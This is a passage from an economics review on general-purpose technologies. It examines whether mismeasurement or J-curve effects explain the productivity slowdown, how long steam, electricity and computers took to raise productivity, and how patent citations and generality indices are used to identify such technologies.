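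McElheran and colleagues call this pattern a J-curve but, unlike Brynjolfsson and colleagues' model, attribute the early losses mainly to real disruption. Plants that used more AI had more half-finished goods on the factory floor, bought more robots and cut staff. Plants over 25 years old also dropped management practices that had worked well, such as having front-line workers review performance figures. This accounts for roughly half of their estimated productivity loss. A plant that gives up good practices loses intangible capital, at least at first. The study therefore supports the view that gains arrive late more than the view that statisticians are overlooking output.

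### Is the error large enough to explain a slowdown?

Labour productivity in American business grew by about 3¼ per cent a year from 1995 to 2004, and by over 1¾ percentage points a year less after that. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) calculated that business output in 2015 would have been \$3 trillion, or 24 per cent, higher if the earlier pace had continued. They looked for the missing output in computer hardware and software, in free services such as Facebook and Google, and in several other places where the statistics are weak. They found considerable mismeasurement, but no sign that it had got worse since the early 2000s, as it would have had to do to explain the slowdown. Correcting for it made the slowdown in labour productivity larger, because computing equipment had been badly measured during the boom as well.

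The J-curve estimates don't explain much of the slowdown either. The gap between adjusted and official productivity widened from 11.3 per cent at the end of 2004 to 15.9 per cent at the end of 2017, so the correction adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. Even if there had been no such error before 2004, that would explain less than a fifth of the slowdown. (The comparison is rough, because the J-curve estimates concern total factor productivity.) But much of the gap had already opened by 2004, so the correction also raises growth in the earlier period and explains even less of the change. Even if Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right that official figures understate the level of productivity, most of the slowdown would still be real.

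Uncounted investment also can't hide growth indefinitely. To hide one percentage point of growth every year, it has to rise by about 1 per cent of output every year. After ten years, uncounted retraining and redesign would be taking up an extra tenth of the economy's output. The amount would have to be even larger if earlier investment had started to increase the production of goods that are counted, because that would raise measured growth. An effort that large should be easy to find by asking firms how their employees spend their time.

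### What would refute it

A theory that predicts low productivity now and high productivity later can accommodate almost any disappointing result unless it specifies when productivity should rise. For example, in *The Case of the Missing Productivity Growth*, Basu, Fernald and colleagues ran an earlier version of the industry test on both the United States and Britain. The American results fitted the theory, but British productivity growth showed no link to earlier computing investment. It was higher in industries where computing capital was growing fast and lower in those where new investment in computing was growing fast. They argued that the British results were also consistent with a general-purpose technology.

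In the version published in 2004, Basu and colleagues tentatively suggested that growth in British total factor productivity could pick up over the next decade. But British labour productivity grew slowly from early 2008, according to a summary from the Canadian research centre CSLS. The forecast doesn't count as a success for the theory, but it isn't a clear failure either, because the financial crisis intervened and the forecast concerned a different measure of productivity.

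The American slowdown is just as hard to interpret. *Productivity in the Slow Lane* (Wang and Pearson, 2014) found that productivity growth sped up and then slowed in a wide range of industries. This could mean that firms had finished benefiting from their earlier investment, that they had begun a new round of investment, or that computers could do little more to raise productivity.

A fair test of the J-curve would fix the length of the delay in advance and measure the uncounted work directly, for example by surveying the hours that firms spend on retraining and redesign. If those hours were few, or did not rise while measured growth was slowing, the J-curve could not explain the slowdown. That explanation would also be doubtful if the firms that spent the most hours were no more productive than similar firms once the delay had passed. If the manufacturers that used AI in 2017 were still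 less productive than similar firms long after 2021, that would suggest their early losses were not the temporary dip that the J-curve predicts.

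## How long did steam, electricity and computers take to raise productivity?

Steam power had its largest effect on British productivity growth 80 to 100 years after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. American factories made their big productivity gains from electricity about 40 years after the first large power station opened in 1882. Computers took between 24 and 43 years to raise productivity, depending on which machine one counts from. Economists mostly agree about when productivity picked up in each case, but agree less about how much of the pickup each technology caused. The dates alone don't show whether the delays have been getting shorter.

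### Crediting growth to a single technology

Growth accounting ordinarily treats all capital alike. To find out what one technology contributed, economists separate the capital that embodies it, such as steam engines or computers, from everything else. They also separate out productivity gains in the industry that supplies it. The technology's contribution to yearly growth in labour productivity is then

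$$c_T = s_T \, g_{K_T/H} + w_T \, g_{A_T}$$

Here $K_T/H$ is the technology's capital per hour worked, and $s_T$ is that capital's share of national income. $A_T$ is total factor productivity in the supplying industry, and $w_T$ is that industry's output relative to GDP. The first term is larger when workers get more computers, and the second is larger when manufacturers get better at making them.

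Both weights are tiny when a technology is new, so even very fast growth adds little to the total. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) reports that horsepower per worker from Britain's stationary steam engines grew by 4.3 per cent a year from 1760 to 1800. But the engines earned only 0.1 per cent of national income, so this growth added about 0.004 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth. From 1870 to 1910 horsepower per worker grew a little more slowly, by 3.9 per cent a year, but it added 0.09 points because the engines' income share had reached 2.2 per cent.

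Suppose that a technology's capital per hour worked grows by 10 per cent a year, and that its share of income starts at 0.1 per cent and doubles every ten years. It adds 0.01 percentage points to annual productivity growth at first, 0.04 after 20 years, 0.16 after 40 and 0.64 after 60. Even without a slump, a period of learning or uncounted investment, its effect would be barely noticeable in national statistics for 40 years, although its capital grew rapidly throughout.

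The method measures what a technology contributed, which is different from how much faster the economy grew because of it. Without railways, investors would have put their money into something else, so the economic historian Robert Fogel argued that only the second term should count. The method can also understate a technology's contribution, because it leaves out spillovers. If electric motors allow a manufacturer to redesign a factory, the method counts the gain as total factor productivity growth in the rest of the economy.

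### Steam in Britain

Crafts looked at three uses of steam: stationary engines, railways and steamships. The table gives their contributions to British labour productivity growth, in percentage points a year.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
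| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam contributed very little to productivity growth during the classic years of the Industrial Revolution. Based on Crafts's figures, output per worker in the whole economy grew by about 0.4 per cent a year from 1780 to 1831 and by about 1.15 per cent a year from 1831 to 1873. Steam accounted for roughly a twentieth of that growth in the first period and a quarter in the second.

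Early steam engines were expensive to run. The Newcomen engine, which preceded Watt's, burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds, high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century burned 5, and those of the early twentieth century burned 2. Steam power cost a textile mill in the Manchester area about £20 per horsepower a year in both 1800 and 1830, but £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910. Water power was good enough for many purposes, and steam did not match it until 1830, when each supplied 165,000 horsepower. By 1870 steam supplied about 2 million horsepower, though mines and cotton mills still used almost half of it.

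Engineers knew about high-pressure steam long before most of industry used it. Cornish tin mines adopted it early in the nineteenth century because coal was very expensive there. Lancashire had cheap coal, and its mill owners cared more about reliability, so high pressure didn't pay there until a better boiler appeared in the early 1840s. Shipowners waited even longer because coal took up space they needed for cargo. In 1870 a steamship could profitably travel about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s, more efficient engines and cheap steel had brought the Far East within range.

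Nobody recorded total factor productivity in the supply of steam power, so Crafts inferred it from costs. In 1900 prices, the annual cost of a horsepower fell from £7.9 in 1870 to £4.0 in 1910. He takes this fall of 1.7 per cent a year as the growth in productivity. Multiplying the saving of £3.9 by the 9.66 million horsepower in use gives £37.7 million, or 1.84 per cent of GDP. Spread over 40 years, this is about 0.05 percentage points a year. The calculation assumes that factories would have used just as much steam at the old price, so it probably overstates the saving a little.

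The delay is long partly because steam is treated as one technology. Railways provided well over half of steam's peak contribution in 1850–70, while stationary engines alone never contributed more than 0.14 points a year. The first major railway, the Liverpool and Manchester line, opened only in 1830. If railways are counted as a separate general-purpose technology, as they are in the broad lists, they reached their peak effect within 20 to 40 years.

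Including spillovers probably wouldn't change the timing of steam's contribution. Before 1850, they would most likely have appeared in textiles, but inventors had developed all the major textile machines for other sources of power. Later engines may have had larger side effects. The Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, gave a smoother flow of power and made bigger factories practical. Adding such gains to the table would concentrate steam's contribution even more in the second half of the century. Fogel's stricter measure, which counts only the productivity term, doesn't change the timing either. It puts steam's contribution at 0.04 points a year in 1830–50, 0.21 in 1850–70 and 0.16 in 1870–1910.

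Crafts's results also count against some theorists' suggestion that Britain slowed down in the late nineteenth century because steam was exhausted and electricity was not yet ready. Steam engines added 0.18 percentage points a year to growth in industrial output per worker in 1830–70 and 0.39 points in 1870–1910. Any decline in productivity gains from steam across the whole economy was well below 0.1 points a year.

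### Electricity in American factories

In a nineteenth-century factory, a steam engine or water wheel turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand within reach of the shafts. Devine (1982), in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, describes how electric motors replaced this arrangement in three stages. Factory owners first used one large motor to turn the same long shafts. They then divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft (group drive). Finally, they removed the shafts and gave every machine its own motor (unit drive).

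The first two stages changed the power source but left much of the factory unchanged. Unit drive allowed manufacturers to arrange machines in the order of the work, usually on a single floor, so materials moved through faster and with less backtracking. Buildings could be lighter because the walls no longer held up heavy shafts. Workers could also alter one department without stopping the others. Devine finds that electric drive saved only a little energy and sometimes lowered the total cost of running machines. The larger gain was greater output from the same labour and capital.

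Steam engines still provided about 80 per cent of the power for driving factory machines around 1900. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts electricity's share at just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929, after growing by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades.

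According to Devine, output per hour in manufacturing rose by 28 per cent from 1899 to 1919, and then by 72 per cent in the next ten years. Output per unit of capital fell by 30 per cent in the earlier period and rose by 52 per cent in the later one. If manufacturers had only given each worker more machines, output per hour would have risen while output per unit of capital stayed flat or fell. Both rose after 1919, as one would expect if better layouts made both workers and equipment more productive.

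The gains were also widespread, with total factor productivity speeding up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries in the 1920s. David and Wright borrow a comparison to describe this pattern, likening it to yeast, which makes everything rise together, rather than mushrooms, which pop up here and there for unrelated reasons. Such broad gains are more likely to have had a cause common to all of manufacturing than to have come from a lucky run of separate inventions. The surge was weaker outside manufacturing. Productivity rose over the decade by 76 per cent in manufacturing, 41 per cent in mining, 14 per cent in farming and 22 per cent in the private economy as a whole.

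This took until the 1920s partly because electricity was expensive. Rates fell substantially in real terms only after 1914–17, once utilities had built large central stations and connected them over wide areas. Many owners also had working factories designed around shafts and belts, and would have lost money by replacing them early. The economic historian Paul David made this argument in 1990 to explain why computers, too, might take decades to raise productivity. The investment boom of the 1920s gave manufacturers a reason to build new plants, which could use unit drive from the start.

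David and Wright reject a purely technological explanation. More than a million Europeans a year had moved to the United States in the decade before 1914, but the war and then new laws largely stopped them. By the early 1920s an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70 per cent more, relative to other prices, than it had ten years earlier. Employers hired more selectively, and workers changed jobs less often. Both changes suited electrified plants, where one careless worker could disrupt the flow of production. Henry Ford's moving assembly line, which other manufacturers copied in the same years, worked better with electric wiring than with shafts.

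It is therefore hard to say how much of the surge electricity caused. The best evidence specific to electricity is that output per unit of capital rose more in industries that electrified more, and this link strengthened during the 1920s. But this is only a correlation, and expanding industries that built many new plants would have had both modern motors and modern management.

Other countries provide a check because they adopted the same motors under different conditions. Ristuccia and Solomou compared five countries and found no general boost from electric power, with gains that varied widely across economies and industries. They conclude that knowing a technology is general-purpose doesn't help much in predicting growth. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, a later version of David and Wright's paper, finds more of a pattern and compares factory electrification in the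 United States with that in Japan in the 1920s and Britain in the 1930s.

These findings conflict less than they first appear to, because measures of electricity use don't distinguish a motor turning an old line shaft from motors in a redesigned factory, and most of the gain came from the redesign. Two countries could therefore use equal amounts of electricity and get very different productivity gains. But this explanation also supports much of Ristuccia and Solomou's argument. If the benefit depends on new plants, scarce labour and good management, the American surge doesn't establish a normal delay that other countries should expect.

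### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark became known as the Solow paradox. According to growth accounting, computers did contribute to measured productivity growth, but other sources of growth were weak.

Crafts compares steam's effect on productivity growth with estimates for computer hardware, software and telecommunications equipment in American business outside farming. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, two economists at the Federal Reserve, made those estimates. The numbers below are in percentage points a year.

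| | 1974–1990 | 1991–1995 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing capital per hour | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Productivity gains in making it | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| **Total from computing** | **0.68** | **0.87** | **1.79** |
| Other capital | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Other total factor productivity | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

Computing already accounted for half of labour productivity growth in 1974–90, when Solow was writing. It contributed 0.68 percentage points a year, more than steam ever did in Britain. Crafts applied similar accounting to steam, electricity and computing in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001) and concluded that computing's contribution was relatively large before 1995. He suggests that the real paradox may be that people expected so much so soon.

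After 1995 growth picked up by 0.89 points a year, while computing's contribution rose by 0.92, enough on these figures to explain the entire pickup. Nearly 0.4 points of this came from the industries that make the equipment, and most of the rest came from their customers buying much more of it. The table doesn't separate the gains from reorganising work, which would be included in "other total factor productivity". That line fell slightly after 1995, but there may still have been such gains, because uncounted investment or a decline in something unrelated could have caused the fall.

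The comparison with steam somewhat favours computing. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, so a machine that is twice as good counts as more capital. Crafts could measure steam engines only by horsepower. He estimates that the quality adjustment adds a little under 0.1 points a year to each of computing's two contributions. Without it, computing would have contributed about 0.5 points a year in 1974–90, still above steam's peak of 0.41.

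The surge ended around 2004, and Byrne and colleagues found that the slowdown that followed was mostly real. The accounting shows how a boom can end while a technology remains as important as ever. Computing capital earned 6.3 per cent of income in 1996–2001, so its contribution of 1.02 points implies that computing capital per hour was growing by about 16 per cent a year. If that growth halved, the contribution would drop to about 0.5 points, even though workers would still get more computing power every year. The contribution can be sustained only if firms keep adding computing capital at the same pace or computing takes a larger share of income.

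David and Wright think that the electrification surge of the 1920s in many ways began an era of high growth that continued, after the interruption of the Depression, into the 1970s. The computing surge, by contrast, gave way to a slowdown after about nine years, so it is risky to treat the years after 1995 as the equivalent of the 1920s and expect decades of fast growth to follow.

### Trial and error in French cotton mills

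National statistics can date a surge in productivity, but they can't easily show what firms were doing beforehand. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) studies a case where individual factories left good records. In the 1760s and 1770s, British inventors developed machines that spun many cotton threads at once. French businessmen later adopted them, which meant moving spinning from workers' homes into mills.

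Cotton-spinning machines were much better than the spinning wheel from the start. By one estimate, the first version of the spinning jenny alone tripled what a worker could produce. But nobody knew how to design a mill around them. Owners had to arrange the machines so that cotton moved steadily from one to the next, carry power to every floor, let in enough daylight and keep the vibration from shaking the walls apart. Cotton dust burned easily, so lighting the mill with gas was dangerous. Managers also needed a new way to pay workers, because piece rates made little sense once the pace of the production line determined how much each person produced.

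Juhász and colleagues collected government surveys of 340 cotton mills in 1806 and 528 in 1840. They compared these with ironworks and paper mills, which also adopted new technology in the same period but had operated as factories for centuries. Output per worker grew by about 2.4 per cent a year in cotton, 2.35 per cent in metallurgy and 0.7 per cent in paper. Without compounding, cotton's growth adds up to 82 per cent over the 34 years, all of it after the mills had mechanised.

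In cotton, productivity grew fastest at the bottom of the industry, while in metallurgy and paper, good and bad plants improved more evenly. In 1806 a cotton mill at the 90th percentile of productivity produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th. By 1840 the ratio had fallen to 3.2, because productivity had risen by 3.9 per cent a year near the bottom and by only 1 per cent near the top. Most of the bad cotton mills closed rather than improving, and better ones opened.

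Several details suggest that mill owners were learning to organise production, not just to run the machines. Early mills varied almost at random in how many floors they had and how square they were, while later ones were built to similar designs. In 1806, mills that had opened more recently were more productive, even allowing for their newer machines. If experience with the machines had mattered most, older mills should have been more productive. Mills near a highly productive competitor also did better in 1806, but this pattern had disappeared by 1840 and didn't exist in metallurgy or paper.

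The study has data on each industry from only two periods, and the first surveys date from different years: 1794 for paper, 1806 for cotton and 1811 for metallurgy. War and trade blockades affected the French economy between the two periods. The researchers found the same pattern in cotton when they compared mills within the same region, so local conditions are a less likely explanation.

These results are evidence that reorganisation raised productivity slowly, but not that it caused a slump. Even a poorly designed mill probably produced far more per worker than a spinner at home. In Atkeson and Kehoe's model, a plant improves with age, whereas in French cotton later entrants learned from other people's mistakes. An industry could therefore take 30 years to work out what to do even if each new mill started well. The delay may depend on how quickly weak firms close and how easily newcomers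 can copy strong ones.

### Start dates and the slowdown

Jovanovic and Rousseau found the electricity and computer eras in the United States strikingly similar. They begin the electricity era in 1894, when the first hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls started up, and the computer era in 1971, when Intel invented its first microprocessor. The electricity era ends around 1929, when adoption levelled off, while the computer era was still under way when they wrote in 2005. In both eras, productivity grew more slowly than in the decades just before, and growth was weakest near the beginning. Patents and new stock-market listings surged in both.

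Electricity spread more evenly across industries than computing did. By 1975 computing already made up more than 5 per cent of capital in the leading tenth of sectors, but some others hardly used it until after 1985. Computers improved far more quickly. Their prices fell by a factor of about 10,000 relative to other consumer prices, while electricity prices fell by a factor of about 10. Yet households didn't adopt computers any faster. About as many homes had a personal computer 30 years after 1971 as had electricity 30 years after 1894.

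In several models, share prices fall suddenly if a new general technology takes investors by surprise, because old capital loses value. This prediction fits computers but not electricity. American share prices collapsed in 1973–74, soon after the microprocessor appeared, but did not fall in a similar way in the early 1890s. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that railway companies dominated the market at the time, or that investors came to appreciate electricity gradually. Either could be true, but both explanations were offered after the fact, so they are weak evidence.

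The choice of start dates affects the main result. To avoid picking dates by hand, Jovanovic and Rousseau start each era when the technology reaches a 1 per cent share in the median industry, which gives 1894 for electricity and 1971 for computers. Both technologies were in use earlier. Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station opened in 1882, and by 1952 a mainframe computer could predict the winner of a presidential election.

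The 1 per cent rule treats electricity and computers differently, because it measures electricity as a share of horsepower and computers as a share of the capital stock. Electric motors eventually provided nearly 80 per cent of factory horsepower, so 1 per cent was about an eightieth of the level they reached. In 2003, three decades after computing equipment and software passed 1 per cent of the capital stock, they were still less than a tenth of it, so 1 per cent was more than a tenth of their 2003 level. A rule that treated the two technologies alike would probably start the computer era earlier.

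Dating the computer era from 1952 instead of 1971 would weaken the case that new general technologies bring a slowdown. The era's early years would then include much of the fast growth after the Second World War. The slow growth would come some 20 years after it began, which fits Aghion and Howitt's late slump better than Helpman and Trajtenberg's immediate one. Even with the 1971 date, the microprocessor can't have started the decline, because growth had already been falling for more than a decade, as Jovanovic and Rousseau point out.

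### Have the delays become shorter?

How the delays compare depends on these start dates. The table shows the number of years from each possible start date to the year the productivity surge began. For steam, the end point is instead about 1850, when steam's contribution was approaching its peak.

| Technology | Start | Surge | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | about 1850 | 81 years |
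| Electricity, United States | Pearl Street station, 1882 | 1919 | 37 years |
| Electricity, United States | 1 per cent rule, 1894 | 1919 | 25 years |
| Computers, United States | Election forecast, 1952 | 1995 | 43 years |
| Computers, United States | 1 per cent rule, 1971 | 1995 | 24 years |

Steam took much longer than the other technologies to raise productivity, and a different start date is unlikely to change that. Watt's engine improved on Newcomen's, so counting from the earlier engine would make the delay longer. Steam was also slower than computing when both are measured by their contribution to productivity growth. Steam took until 1850–70 to contribute 0.41 percentage points a year, whereas computing averaged 0.68 points over 1974–90, a period that ended 38 years after the 1952 forecast.

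The delay did not clearly change between electricity and computers. It is almost identical under the 1 per cent rule and slightly longer for computers if both eras start with the earlier machines. Counting electricity from 1882 and computers from 1971 would make the delay 13 years shorter for computers, but that mixes two definitions. In any case, three technologies in two countries are too few to establish a trend.

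The price of computing fell so quickly that firms bought much more of it each year, which raised its measured contribution whether or not they reorganised their work. The improvement since steam therefore doesn't show that firms have learned to reorganise faster. French mill owners took about 30 years to eliminate bad designs, and American manufacturers took about 35 years to get from the first electric motor in a factory, in the mid-1880s, to the productivity surge of the 1920s. These periods are a better measure of how long reorganisation takes, and they are nearly the same length although the events were some 80 years apart.

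## Can the spread from general to specific inventions be measured?

Researchers can measure part of this spread, mostly by counting how often later patents in different fields cite an earlier one. Each patent describes a single invention, so patents can show what inventors were doing long before national productivity statistics changed. Citation counts have identified computing as a general-purpose technology, but the results for electricity are awkward. None of the main studies directly tests whether research on a general technology and research in the industries that use it make each other more productive.

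### What a patent citation records

An American patent lists earlier patents on related technology. If patent B cites patent A, B builds on something that A disclosed, and B's owner cannot claim rights over that part. Applicants must disclose the relevant earlier work they know of, but the patent examiner decides which patents to cite. Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2001) built a large database of American patents and citations for other researchers and described it in *The NBER Patent Citation Data File*.

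The usual measure of how widely an invention spreads is the generality index. For patent $i$ it is

$$G_i = 1 - \sum_j s_{ij}^2$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the share of the citations to patent $i$ that come from patents in field $j$. Suppose that ten later patents cite a patent and that they are spread evenly over five fields. Each share is 0.2, the squares add up to 0.20, and the patent scores 0.80. If eight of the ten come from one field and two other fields supply one each, the squares add up to 0.66 and the score is 0.34. A patent with all its citations from one field scores zero.

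The index measures only breadth. A patent with a thousand citations spread evenly over five fields also scores 0.80, although it probably mattered much more than the one with ten.

The index also gives patents with few citations too low a score. Suppose an invention is equally useful in five fields but has only two citations so far. The chance that they come from different fields is 80 per cent, which gives a score of 0.5, and the chance that they come from the same field is 20 per cent, which gives zero. The average is 0.4, half the invention's true score of 0.8. Researchers correct for this by multiplying the index by $N/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the number of citations. With two citations this doubles the score, so the average is right, but any single patent still scores either 0 or 1. For the two patents with ten citations, the correction raises the scores from 0.80 to 0.89 and from 0.34 to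 0.38.

The score depends on how the patent office draws the boundaries between fields, and no formula corrects for this. A patent whose ten citations all come from chemistry scores zero if the office treats chemistry as one field, but 0.80 if the office divides chemistry into five fields and the citations are spread evenly over them.

Citations can also miss the kind of spread the theory describes. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, better chips make writing software more worthwhile for a bank. The bank's programmers don't have to learn anything from the chip designers' patents, and if they patent their software, they may have no reason to cite those patents. Citations are better suited to tracking what Griliches called true knowledge spillovers, where one research team borrows another's ideas.

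### Searching three million patents

Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data*, looked for general-purpose technologies among nearly three million American patents granted between 1967 and 1999. They expected patents on these technologies to receive many citations, from their own field and many others. They also expected the citations to arrive later than usual, and the citing fields to be growing quickly as inventors developed inventions to complement the new technology.

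Almost half of all patents receive at most one citation, so they concentrated on the 780 most cited. These are about one in 3,700 patents but receive one in 100 citations.

Each measure used alone identified different kinds of patents. The patents with the highest generality were mostly in chemicals. Those whose citing fields grew fastest were almost all in computing and communications. Those with long citation delays were mostly in older, slow-moving technologies such as packaging. One exception was a computer architecture patent that Siemens applied for in 1976. Hardly anyone cited it until after it expired in 1994, but it had over 200 citations by the time of the study.

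Hall and Trajtenberg suspected that the result for chemicals partly reflected the classification. The American system splits what is really one large chemical class into a series of classes, while some branches of physics have only one class each. They therefore calculated generality using five ways of grouping patents, including two based on industries instead of technical fields. The international patent classification also put chemicals at the top, which they found somewhat reassuring. The industry groupings had a different problem, because they relied on how Canadian examiners had assigned patents to industries between 1990 and 1993, before there were many software or internet patents.

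Hall and Trajtenberg then looked for patents that ranked in the top fifth of the 780 on three measures at once: their own generality, the generality of the patents citing them, and the growth of their field over the next five years. Twenty patents met all three criteria under at least one of the five groupings, and 18 of them were in information and communication technology. Seven of those covered object-oriented or windows-based software, four covered internet commerce and communication, and only one covered semiconductor manufacturing. Hall and Trajtenberg called the exercise "a qualified success" and concluded that the general-purpose technology of the 1980s and 1990s was the set of techniques that let networked computers work together and interact with their users.

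That seems fair, but the method favoured computing. Field growth was one of the three criteria, and data-processing classes dominated the fastest-growing fields throughout the period. Some of that growth had legal causes. From the mid-1980s, semiconductor companies built up stocks of patents to fend off lawsuits and trade licences with one another, which would have increased citations even if the technology had spread no further.

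The number of finalists isn't informative either. If the three criteria were unrelated, about six of the 780 patents would pass by chance under any one grouping, and between six and 31 could pass under at least one of the five. The evidence is in which technologies passed, but the two patents from outside computing are hard to see as general-purpose technologies. One covers a process for making paper and treating sewage, and the other covers absorbable surgical stitches.

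Hall and Trajtenberg treat the 20 patents as symptoms of a general technology spreading, and don't argue that they were its source. One of the patents, which Charles Freeny applied for in 1983, later became the basis of legal claims against Microsoft and Apple over selling things online, a use Freeny probably didn't have in mind.

### Why electricity scored badly

In *Was electricity a general purpose technology?*, Moser and Nicholas (2004) used patent citations to test whether electricity qualified as a general-purpose technology. They found that it didn't, though electricity ought to pass any test that works. They sorted 1920s patents belonging to publicly traded companies into electrical, chemical, mechanical and other inventions, then measured how widely patents from 1976 to 2002 cited them.

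Electrical patents were highly original, in that they seldom cited earlier patents. But they had lower generality scores than chemical patents, received fewer citations each and were cited sooner. Moser and Nicholas concluded that electricity did not meet the usual definitions of a general-purpose technology.

The dates are a serious problem for this conclusion. Computerised citation records were available only from the mid-1970s, so the first citations the study could count came about half a century after the inventions. Suppose that an electric motor patent of 1925 led to new machines in ten industries by 1940, and that inventors in the 1980s built on those machines and cited them. The motor patent would get no credit. Petralia's 2017 draft, *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT*, points out that using late citations assumes that citation patterns stay stable enough over time to still reflect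 an invention's early influence.

Bekar and colleagues raise several other objections. Patents for inventions that need electricity, such as radios, televisions, household machines and electronic computers, did not typically mention it as a necessary condition. People also have less reason to cite a technology as it becomes more familiar. And much of what electricity made possible was never patented, including many elements of the factory redesign that produced the large gains of the 1920s.

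The boundary between fields also matters here. One of the most general patents in Moser and Nicholas's sample was for an electric contact, a part that opens and closes a circuit. They remarked that its distinguishing feature was a chemical discovery, an alloy of silver and copper that resists damage from heat and sparks. Bekar and colleagues count the contact as part of the cluster of inventions that make up electrical technology, whatever kind of discovery lay behind it. They also note that Moser and Nicholas left out computers and communications for lack of data.

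These objections show that citations undercount electricity's influence. But chemical companies also make improvements that they don't patent, so undercounting explains why electricity ranked below chemicals only if it is greater for electricity. The redesign of factories is a good reason to think it is, but nobody has measured either undercount. Bekar and colleagues also point out that almost every activity in a developed economy used electricity between 1976 and 2002. That shows wide use, which is a different criterion from prompting others to invent.

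They also argue that patent data can never show that a technology is *not* general-purpose. Evidence missing from patents may exist elsewhere, so patents give only a minimum estimate of what a technology made possible. This argument can be reasonable, although it seems to protect the theory from contrary evidence. Suppose that three in ten general-purpose technologies score highly on some patent measure, compared with two in a hundred other technologies. A high score then multiplies the odds that a technology is general-purpose by 15, while a low score reduces those odds by less than a third. The argument works only if few ordinary technologies score highly, and the stitches and the sewage process suggest that some do.

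*In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) answered Moser and Nicholas with productivity data from Swedish industry. It found that electrification clearly raised output per unit of energy in the broad branches of industry that used electricity for several purposes. This is evidence that users benefited, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from new inventions.

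### Comparison groups, words and claims

Later studies tried to avoid some of these problems. In *An empirical test for general purpose technology*, Feldman and Yoon (2012) examined recombinant DNA, a method of joining genetic material from different sources. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed the method in the 1970s. Feldman and Yoon tested whether the Cohen–Boyer patents were unusual in how well they complemented other technologies, how widely they applied and how sharply they departed from earlier technology.

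Their main improvement was to compare these patents with a control group of similar origin. This removes much of the doubt about whether a high score simply reflects the kind of source the patents came from. They concluded that patent data may be able to reveal the characteristics of a general-purpose technology. This claim is modest, and the test was fairly easy because biologists already knew how important the method was. Bekar and colleagues add that recombinant DNA is only one element of a broader general-purpose technology, biotechnology. If so, even a perfect measure of the Cohen–Boyer patents would miss part of biotechnology's effect.

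Petralia studied whole technologies rather than individual patents, and used evidence from the time instead of late citations. His 2017 draft uses American patents going back to 1836. Electrical and electronic inventions made up 1.1 per cent of patents in 1850, 3.3 per cent in 1880 and 9.6 per cent in 1930. Over the same 80 years, the chemical share rose only from 10.2 to 12.1 per cent, and the mechanical share fell. By this measure, electricity looks far more dynamic than it does in Moser and Nicholas's study.

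Growth in patents covers only one of the criteria. Petralia (2020), in *Mapping General Purpose Technologies with Patent Data*, added measures of the other two:

| Criterion | What Petralia counts |
|---|---|
| Continued improvement | Growth in the technology's own patents |
| Wide use | Patents in any field whose text uses the technology's vocabulary |
| Complementarity | Patents that make claims in the technology and in another one |

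Searching the text of patents addresses part of Bekar and colleagues' complaint. A washing machine patent that mentions an electric motor now counts as a use of electricity even if it cites no electrical patent. Joint claims come closer to measuring innovational complementarity, because a patent that claims both an electrical device and a new use for a chemical shows an inventor combining the two. But unpatented inventions are still missing. A joint claim also doesn't show that progress in electricity made the chemical work more worthwhile, since the inventor might have done it anyway.

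Petralia tried these measures on electricity in the early twentieth century and on computing and communications. He also found that sectors with more patents in a general-purpose technology grew faster. The patents may have caused the growth, but fast-growing sectors can also afford more research.

Counties offer more cases to compare than sectors do. The 2017 draft found that incomes and wages rose more in American counties where electrical invention spread between 1860 and 1930, and *GPTs and growth* (Petralia, 2021) studied the effects on counties in the 1920s. The comparison is possible because different kinds of invention spread to different places, with a correlation of only 0.36 between a county having electrical patents and having mechanical ones. The draft controls for mineral deposits and for the number of post offices, a proxy for the presence of the state, but inventors may still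 have moved to places that were about to do well for other reasons.

In *Crossover Inventions and Knowledge Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Lo and Sutthiphisal studied crossover inventions, which are specific inventions that apply a general technology in another industry. In the late nineteenth century, for example, an inventor might have used electricity to improve a machine unrelated to the electrical industry. If inventors had learned mainly from nearby electrical firms, these inventions should have clustered around those firms. Lo and Sutthiphisal found that knowledge passing between industries had little influence on where crossover inventions appeared.

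This fits Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model quite well, because the model requires only a better or cheaper input, which users can buy from anywhere. But it casts doubt on measures based on borrowed ideas, which may track the wrong kind of link. Researchers have since applied many of the same patent measures to artificial intelligence, where these doubts also apply.

### Spillovers in productivity

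Other economists ask whether one firm's research raises another firm's productivity, without looking at the inventions themselves. This is hard to measure because another company's research can help a firm by giving it ideas and hurt it by taking its customers. If the two effects cancel out, a simple comparison shows no spillover even when much knowledge has passed between the firms.

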